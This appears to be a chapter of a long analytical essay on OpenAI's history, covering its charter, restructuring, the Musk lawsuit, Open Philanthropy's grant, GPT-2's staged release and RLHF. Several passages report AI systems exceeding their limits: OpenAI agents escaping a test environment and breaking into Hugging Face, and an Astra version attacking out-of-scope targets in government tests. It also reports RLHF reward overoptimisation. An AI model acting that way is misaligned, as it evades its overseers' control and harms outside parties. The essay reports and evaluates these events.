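The charter's most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This was a serious answer to the worry about racing, but OpenAI itself would have to judge that a competitor was both closer to AGI and careful enough, and its staff and investors would have strong reasons to disagree. In September 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its stated purpose. An Anthropic researcher who resigned that month said that both companies were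 racing and neither was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

OpenAI's nonprofit structure failed because of money and control. By the summer of 2017, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all thought that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Musk wanted more than half the shares in a new company and "unequivocally" wanted control at the start, though he said this would change quickly. That September, Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. Nine minutes later, Musk told them to leave or remain a nonprofit. Donations might have delayed the change. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy had already made OpenAI a $30 million grant, disliked the move to a for-profit structure and may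 have offered more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. But Karpathy put DeepMind's operating costs for 2016 alone at about $250 million, excluding computing.

Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap still allowed large returns, since a $10 million investment could pay out $1 billion before reaching it. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The hardest test of the board's control came in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

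In 2025 OpenAI converted the capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit now holds shares in the company instead of a claim on profits above the cap. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reports that Brockman, in court, valued these shares at more than $150 billion and called the nonprofit the best-resourced in history. With OpenAI valued at $852 billion, that would be about 18 percent of the company. But the nonprofit no longer stands to receive almost everything if OpenAI succeeds beyond all expectation.

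OpenAI can still slow down when it is worried enough. In August 2026 it paused part of its frontier training after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September. Between the two pauses it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In January 2018, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years.

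### The trial and the founders' motives

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit, and Musk said so repeatedly when he announced an appeal (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*).

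The evidence makes the founders look less high-minded than their announcement did. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the notes when she sent the case to trial (Fortune, 2026). His stake is now worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Brockman linked Musk's ambitions to an $80 billion plan for a city on Mars, while Musk said he had wanted a counterweight to Google after its co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans (*A Billion-Dollar Myth*).

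Both sides in the lawsuit had an interest in choosing the evidence that most embarrassed the other, and Brockman's notes date from two years after the founding. Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence of what he believed then, because he wrote it privately and long before any lawsuit. It suggests the worry about Google was real. By 2017 the same people were also fighting over money and power, and the safeguards depended on them continuing to put the mission first.

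### Whether Google would have scaled language models anyway

In July 2026, Musk said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the AI race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He runs a competing AI company, but he was also admitting a mistake of his own.

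Google had the means to build large language models first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of its divisions, had about 100,000 graphics chips to OpenAI's 600. But Ngo recalls that senior scientists at Google's DeepMind lab thought intelligence needed a body of some kind, perhaps a simulated one, and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. This changed when the researcher Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to hurry. DeepMind began work on its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020.

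The journalist Karen Hao goes much further in her book *Empire of AI*. She argues that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and that the race to build ever larger models could only have started there, because only OpenAI combined billionaire backing, a peculiar ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo, who quotes the passage, replies that Hao does not take Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, seriously enough. As computing gets cheaper, a model that once needed a billionaire's support becomes affordable on an ordinary research budget, and somebody else will build it.

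Ngo is probably right that others would have built large language models without OpenAI, but they could have done so years later. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI was willing to spend eight times as much on one language model as anyone else, and that the cost of computing halves every two years. Other laboratories could then afford the same model after six years (three halvings), or after three years if their budgets also doubled every two years.

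Because DeepMind started slowly, OpenAI seems likely to have brought language models forward by at least a year, though perhaps AGI by less, since it may depend on other advances too. At the invented rate used in the break-even example, 0.02 percentage points of risk per week, losing a year would add about one percentage point. OpenAI's safety work would have to remove more than that to reduce risk overall, unless time lost so long before AGI matters much less.

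The comparison also depends on what Google would have done with less competition. Hassabis would have had less reason to rush and a better chance of keeping the work within the secluded team he preferred, but almost nobody outside Google would have been able to check it.

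## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, when OpenAI was fifteen months old, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would grant it $30 million in three yearly payments of $10 million. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including faster research. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI behaved. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. TechStory reports that the payments came through a nonprofit controlled by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and main backer of Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

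The board seat was the main reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and above all on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It thought general support would probably also do some good, but did not explain why. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

### What Open Philanthropy expected

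Open Philanthropy began by guessing who would build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole world. It looked for groups outside universities and government that were openly trying to build such AI, led the field technically and employed top researchers. It found two, OpenAI and DeepMind, and a possible third, the start-up Vicarious.

Close involvement with one of these groups would help create good conditions for safety research and make the subject more respectable. It would also give Open Philanthropy a part in policy discussions if transformative AI began to look near. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research.

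The grant was far larger than anything Open Philanthropy had given to groups that worked only on AI risk. Open Philanthropy explained that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence than those groups. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than bet on one line of research. A critic later calculated that the same money could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for roughly a decade at 2017 costs.

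Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI about openness. It thought that distributing AI widely might reduce the danger, but might increase it if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. It listed Scott Alexander's essay against openness among its sources. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but it expected new ones and hoped that different starting assumptions would lead to useful discussions.

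Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading groups. The choice was reasonable, and many people with no such ties would have made it. But the disclosure doesn't show how much independent advice Open Philanthropy had on whether OpenAI deserved the money.

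### The missing question about speed

In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy did not weigh the chance that $30 million would bring AGI forward. It noted that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art, and OpenAI could use the grant for that work. The closest it came to addressing that possibility was a general remark that it expected continuing progress in AI to be good for society, with some risks.

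Open Philanthropy's staff may have discussed acceleration in private. The published text was a summary, and they wrote that explaining their full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". They defended the size by pointing to the possibility that transformative AI would come within 20 years. Someone who expected AGI to be many decades away could have thought that losing a few months hardly mattered, but the loss is most likely to matter if AGI comes soon.

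Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether the two organisations still agreed about risk, and whether OpenAI was becoming a positive force for safety. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few groups likely to make progress towards transformative AI. Faster progress at OpenAI would have made the board seat look more valuable. Only the broad question about being a positive force allowed Open Philanthropy to count faster progress as a harm.

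Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the three-year review. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum searched the forum and Open Philanthropy's website without finding it, then asked whether anybody knew of it, but the only direct reply did not identify a review. The member also found no later grants to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database and inferred that it had judged the grant unfavourably. That may be right, but OpenAI also no longer needed a charity's money, because by the end of the grant it had a for-profit company and $1 billion from Microsoft.

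### How much the money mattered

OpenAI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show how each payment compared with OpenAI's income. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes that OpenAI recorded each $10 million payment in the year it arrived.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Grant as share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
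| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 | 30% |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 | 30% |

The nonprofit's 2019 expenses were low because OpenAI moved its work into its new capped-profit company. From 2016 to 2019 the nonprofit took in about $130.5 million in contributions, of which the grant made up 23 percent. Musk, OpenAI's largest backer, testified that he gave roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, more than a quarter of its expenses. A single payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered this and left about $2 million.

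OpenAI had little in reserve. If it had spent the same amount without these payments or any replacement for them, it would have ended 2017 almost $3 million short and 2018 almost $18 million short.

Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that there was an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant. This is surely right, because OpenAI had already been operating for more than a year. He thought it would most likely have raised its next round, and created its for-profit company, earlier than 2019, though its first funders might have committed more instead. He recalled that Altman was friendly and relaxed about the offer, with "no worries if not". Moskovitz doubted that the grant had accelerated OpenAI at all, and hoped it had slowed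 acceleration.

That could be true if the grant let OpenAI stay a nonprofit for longer, which would have delayed the commercial pressure that came with investors.

But Altman was less relaxed about money a year later. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring" with very little cash left after Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. Altman was defending himself against Musk and had an interest in stressing the damage from Musk's withdrawal, but the tax filings confirm the shortfall. At least one of Open Philanthropy's payments arrived when OpenAI was struggling to find other donors.

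Another forum member compared OpenAI's experiments to draws from an urn to explain why this could matter. In the example, each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract major investors. Other donors gave OpenAI about $100 million from 2016 to 2019, which would pay for 100 draws and give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The $30 million grant would pay for another 30 draws and raise the chance to 73 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and OpenAI had many other expenses, but the example shows how $30 million could make a difference to a laboratory that would have existed anyway.

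Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, where investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. To keep going, OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million or so, and a modest result might have been enough to attract it. His experience is relevant, but Vicarious never had to persuade anyone to pay for computing on the scale that OpenAI soon wanted. A smaller budget could have delayed OpenAI's larger experiments even if its survival was never in doubt.

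### The endorsement and the staff it drew

The money may have mattered less than the people who followed it. In *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked about money given to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed only the OpenAI grant in his reply. He called it "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, measured by its counterfactual benefits. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and led it to emphasize alignment more.

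The main harm Greenblatt could imagine was that the grant, as an implicit endorsement, could have encouraged members of the effective altruism movement, from which much of the AI safety community comes, to take jobs at OpenAI. He guessed that people with effective altruist motives had sped up AGI by six months to three years by working there, which was more than most people he spoke to believed. The money itself seemed to have had a tiny effect by comparison. He did not attribute most of those careers to the grant, and he thought these employees had probably done more good than harm through their safety work and influence.

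Greenblatt gave no calculation for his range. Part of the effect depends on whom OpenAI would have hired instead, and Nick Laing, who disagreed with him about the grant, was surprised that the difference could be so large.

Laing's main objection was that neither Open Philanthropy nor Greenblatt had mentioned that the grant itself might have accelerated dangerous AI. He suggested that even a 0.001 percent contribution to the race could make the grant strongly harmful. Greenblatt answered that a race 0.001 percent faster would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, although he expected the real acceleration to be far greater. Laing then guessed that a 0.1 percent speed-up would outweigh the 5 percent gain in focus, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

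If AGI was ten years away, 0.001 percent of that time is less than an hour and 0.1 percent is less than four days. The grant would pass Laing's threshold if it accounted for just over 2 percent of the shortest speed-up that Greenblatt attributed to the staff. So someone could accept Greenblatt's estimate, agree that most of the staff would have gone to OpenAI anyway, and still conclude that the grant did more harm than good. That conclusion depends on how much a 5 percent change in focus at one company reduces the danger, which neither Laing nor Greenblatt had a way to measure.

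Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have done similar work in its place. He also judged the grant separately from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because the grant had bought Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is unclear where he gives his overall verdict, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants.

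His comparison with a less careful company defends OpenAI more than it defends the grant. If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, Open Philanthropy can't take credit for the precedents OpenAI set or blame for its speed. The case for the grant then depends on whether what Open Philanthropy achieved through the board seat outweighs the harm done by its endorsement.

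On the same podcast, Karnofsky said that a funder should not enter a field based on a mistaken theory when a little more research would have exposed the mistake. He said Open Philanthropy tried hard to understand the downsides of its big decisions. The reasons it published for the grant in 2017 don't show that it made this effort for the risk of speeding up AI development.

### What the board seat achieved

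OpenAI's filings list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021 and Helen Toner from 2021 to 2023, according to ProPublica. Karnofsky left because of a potential conflict of interest with his wife's company, Anthropic. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, so outsiders guessed that he had recommended her. The filing for 2017 lists five directors, but during 2021 there were nine, so each director had a smaller share of the vote.

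Moskovitz described Karnofsky's role as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what he could legally share, and said it is hard to prove how much difference one board member makes. Another forum member remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes, which a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing. Open Philanthropy may know that the seat was worth the money, but critics have no reason to take that on trust, because this account is second-hand and outsiders cannot check it.

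The public evidence is mixed at best. Karnofsky had disliked the idea of a for-profit structure, but OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, while he was on the board. A critic on LessWrong later argued that OpenAI was always likely to put capabilities ahead of safety, because companies rarely turn down huge profits. That was harder to see in March 2017, when OpenAI had donors but no investors. Its founders' emails show them arguing over control of a for-profit company only later that year.

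In July 2023 a commenter under Remmelt's post suggested that the grant had been worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the amount used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, the promised amount would be less than 0.1 percent of its supply after four years. Karnofsky had also left the board about two years before the promise, so the promise is weak evidence of his influence.

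The board seat does not seem to have given Open Philanthropy a full view of how OpenAI treated its staff, either. When someone brought up non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in 2022, Karnofsky replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one himself. A critic later objected that he could have asked Toner, who was by then on the board, or his contacts at OpenAI.

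Toner still had a vote on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and opinions of the grant changed with the news over the following days. She left the board after he returned. If her term counts as part of what the grant bought, Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for more than six years, about twice as long as the payments lasted.

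## The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Holden Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board at the time. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger and larger versions, ending with the full one in November. Critics say the decision to withhold it turned a modest research result into world news, provoked others to copy the model, and gave people a reason to laugh at later warnings.

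### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text, according to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data, but it contained no important new algorithm.

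GPT-2 could continue a few opening sentences for a page. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did badly on technical ones. It also made factual blunders, sometimes describing fires burning under water. GPT-2 improved on earlier results even on tasks it had not been trained for. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a long passage, it lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and people score 1 or 2.

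OpenAI's staff also thought about the stronger models that somebody could build just by making GPT-2 bigger. Clark (2024), a member of the team behind the announcement, recalls in the retrospective *Import AI 375* that they did so because capability had risen steadily from the smallest version to the largest.

### What OpenAI said, and what the newspapers said

The announcement listed four ways to misuse such models: writing misleading news, impersonating people, posting abusive or fake content on social media, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model. It called this approach an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who did so first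 and to give the field time to talk.

OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". A day later, the Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Clark spoke more mildly to the Guardian, saying that OpenAI needed to experiment to find out what such models "can and can't do". BetaNews repeated his words in *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released*. The newspapers' phrase fairly summarizes why OpenAI withheld the model, but it leaves out how unsure OpenAI was.

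Some of the most alarming language came from outside OpenAI. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, told The Verge that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech".

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version, and MIT Technology Review described this as a change of position. The sizes below are the corrected figures. OpenAI at first gave slightly lower ones for the three smaller versions.

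| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small version while OpenAI withheld the full one |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners had found useful applications and little sign of misuse |
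| November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than August's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

In November OpenAI said that others had released larger models since August, but that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from (OpenAI's final announcement).

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research groups under legal agreements and monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, so the paper was largely the company's assessment of its own decision.

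Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. They gave three versions the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. They found samples from the two larger versions credible about 75 percent of the time, statistically similar to the real article. In a second study, Kreps and McCain did not hand-pick the samples. Readers' average credibility scores, from the smallest of the three versions to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

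The last step added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous step, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if a developer always compares a new version with the last one it published, each release will seem to add little danger, even when the total increase is large.

Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. A simple program could distinguish the smallest version's text from human writing 88 percent of the time, but the full model's only 74 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI then built a better detector that was right about 95 percent of the time, but it had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. Accuracy has to be that high because people write most text. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are synthetic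 and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts were written by people.

The monitoring found people discussing misuse but no working code and no large-scale abuse. OpenAI could not see what skilled criminals or intelligence agencies were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. Extremists could have done the same, but there was little sign that they had.

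By 2024, Clark thought everything on OpenAI's list had happened, though mostly with much better systems released far later. He judged the harm less significant than the team had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models so far was churning out low-grade content for money, which the team had not foreseen.

### How quickly others copied it

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* how much it would cost to replicate the model. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters of GPT, which had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, so he assumed that 80 chips would be enough. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months.

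Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google let him use the expensive computers for free through a programme for researchers. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he kept it private after talking to other researchers.

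Two master's students at Brown University published their replication of GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000, which Google paid for. The students had no previous experience with language models, and their model performed about as well as the original on most tests. They wrote that they had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions but never reached them. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its contact with such groups was inconsistent.

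The public therefore had a close equivalent of the full model about six months after the announcement, and OpenAI's last three months of withholding the model achieved little. According to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), training GPT-2 originally cost OpenAI $43,000, and Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could train a model of the same quality for about $73. Clark had concluded from an earlier estimate that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years.

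### Whether the caution backfired

It is well documented that withholding GPT-2 brought publicity. Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, pointed out within days in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model and clearly wanted them to write about it. He found some of the headlines "quite apocalyptic", and IEEE Spectrum also considered the media reaction overblown. But GPT-2 would have attracted attention even if OpenAI had released it. Howard wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it, and a release would have let all of them try it.

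The publicity reached some of the people OpenAI was worried about. Solaiman and colleagues believed the talk of misuse on the forums was a response to the press coverage. This is a clear case of what Bostrom called an attention hazard, but it did little damage. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people in them understood little about machine learning.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 also led to more replications than simply releasing it would have, because other researchers saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to "prove us wrong". The Brown students fit this description, since they wanted to show that building such software doesn't take an elite laboratory, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. Another of Clark's examples, the model GROVER, fits less well, because its developers built it to study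 fake news and withheld the largest versions themselves.

Copying GPT-2 would not by itself bring AGI closer. The publicity would have done so only if it persuaded somebody to build bigger models sooner. By August, NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. But OpenAI's February paper had already shown that larger versions worked better, and researchers would have learned this from it even if OpenAI had released the full model at the same time.

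There is no direct evidence on whether the staged release affected investment in OpenAI. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company a month after it announced GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. Lowe noted that publicity can help a nonprofit attract donations, and the GPT-2 announcement ended by inviting people to apply for jobs. OpenAI therefore had a motive to seek publicity, but this does not show that investors cared more about the decision to withhold the model than about the model itself.

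The most serious charge, and the hardest to test, is that the staged release made later warnings less credible. People immediately accused OpenAI of marketing. Howard reported on 15 February that many language researchers saw no reason for the secrecy except to generate hype, and Clark remembers people calling it "weird marketing for a trinket". In 2026 gu-log was still telling readers that OpenAI had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". But people who repeat that story may have distrusted AI companies anyway, and nobody seems to have measured whether it made anyone less willing to believe a later warning.

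Clark's own change of mind is better documented. He concluded from GPT-2 that people like him are fairly good at predicting the kinds of harm but poor at predicting when they will come and how bad they will be. By 2024 this had helped turn him against several policy proposals, including licences for AI developers and a worldwide pause. How a reader judges this effect of the GPT-2 episode will depend on whether they think those policies are necessary or dangerous.

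### What people foresaw in 2019

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, predicted the replications in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He thought a copy would probably be online within a few months, perhaps because some group wanted to "spite OpenAI". He still supported withholding the full model, because he thought researchers needed to practise on "lower-consequence examples" to have habits and rules ready for a truly dangerous model.

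Hugh Zhang had argued the opposite in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), also published in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People who know about Photoshop learn to doubt photographs, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anybody from it. He concluded that the best defence against deceptive technology is to make its power widely known. If he was right, the alarming headlines about GPT-2 did some good. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and stop sharing their work, and suggested that OpenAI at least commit to a release date.

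Howard could not decide whether the model should be released. He thought that releasing it would bring misuse sooner, but that withholding it would leave ordinary people with fewer defences against a government that could easily afford its own model.

Neither these writers nor Lowe warned that a false alarm over GPT-2 might make people ignore a real one later. The talk of hype in February was about OpenAI's motives. Lowe had almost the opposite worry, that sarcastic jokes by famous researchers would teach students to dismiss the social effects of their work. The risk that false alarms damage credibility was well known from the story of the boy who cried wolf, so OpenAI and its critics could have considered it. But critics today cannot point to a prediction that OpenAI ignored.

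The rehearsal that Zelikman wanted had some results. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 also held back larger models, and OpenAI began work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research coalition. OpenAI had chosen its own partners in 2019, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that independent auditors examine models during a staged release and that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

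But practicing staged release is useful only if people follow the same process later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend staged release. It also describes a similar attempt in 2022, when the company Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

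### The restricted releases of 2026

Several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which has its own safety argument for building ever larger models. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests and reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The decision was now about which customers could use which abilities, rather than whether to let anyone download the model, as it had been in 2019.

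Some people still cite GPT-2 when they accuse AI companies of exaggerating. In 2026 one user of a technology forum put it first in a list of past scares, then complained that the newest models had failed to fix a simple bug. The complaint was about hype in general, so it is poor evidence that the memory of GPT-2 made the warnings about Mythos Preview or Astra less credible.

The claims about Astra had much better support than those about GPT-2. In 2019, as Clark admits, OpenAI had tested whether GPT-2 could write convincing news but had not tested impersonation. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. This version completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated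 supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. There had also been a real attack, the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

The public case for restricting Mythos Preview is based more on its general ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That is far beyond anything GPT-2 could do, but the estimate measures capability, and people still have to judge how much of that capability would help an attacker.

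## Learning from human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

Someone who asked GPT-2 a question might get an answer or a list of further questions, because either could plausibly come next on a web page. OpenAI largely solved this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which its safety researchers had developed as a step towards controlling much stronger systems. In November 2022 the company launched ChatGPT, which RLHF had made pleasant to talk to. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and Google and Microsoft began to race each other. Safety researchers have since argued about how much their work contributed to ChatGPT's popularity and the race that followed.

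### How the method works

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate those replies.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores should predict how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

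P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores one point more, and to 95 percent if A scores three points more. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −ln P over all the comparisons, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice.

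Finally, the language model practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training maximises the average value of

r(answer) − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the model gave the answer before this stage, p_new is the probability now, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, scoring 0.3 points more than another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20.

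The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, so a language model optimised too heavily for its scores will produce text that scores well but reads badly. OpenAI's researchers measured this in 2020 with a model that summarised articles. Some optimisation produced summaries that people preferred, but after a certain point further optimisation made them worse. A year earlier, a coding error had flipped the sign of the reward during an overnight training run. Because the raters had given their lowest marks to sexually explicit text, the model was writing only that by the end of the run.

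### A first step towards supervising stronger systems

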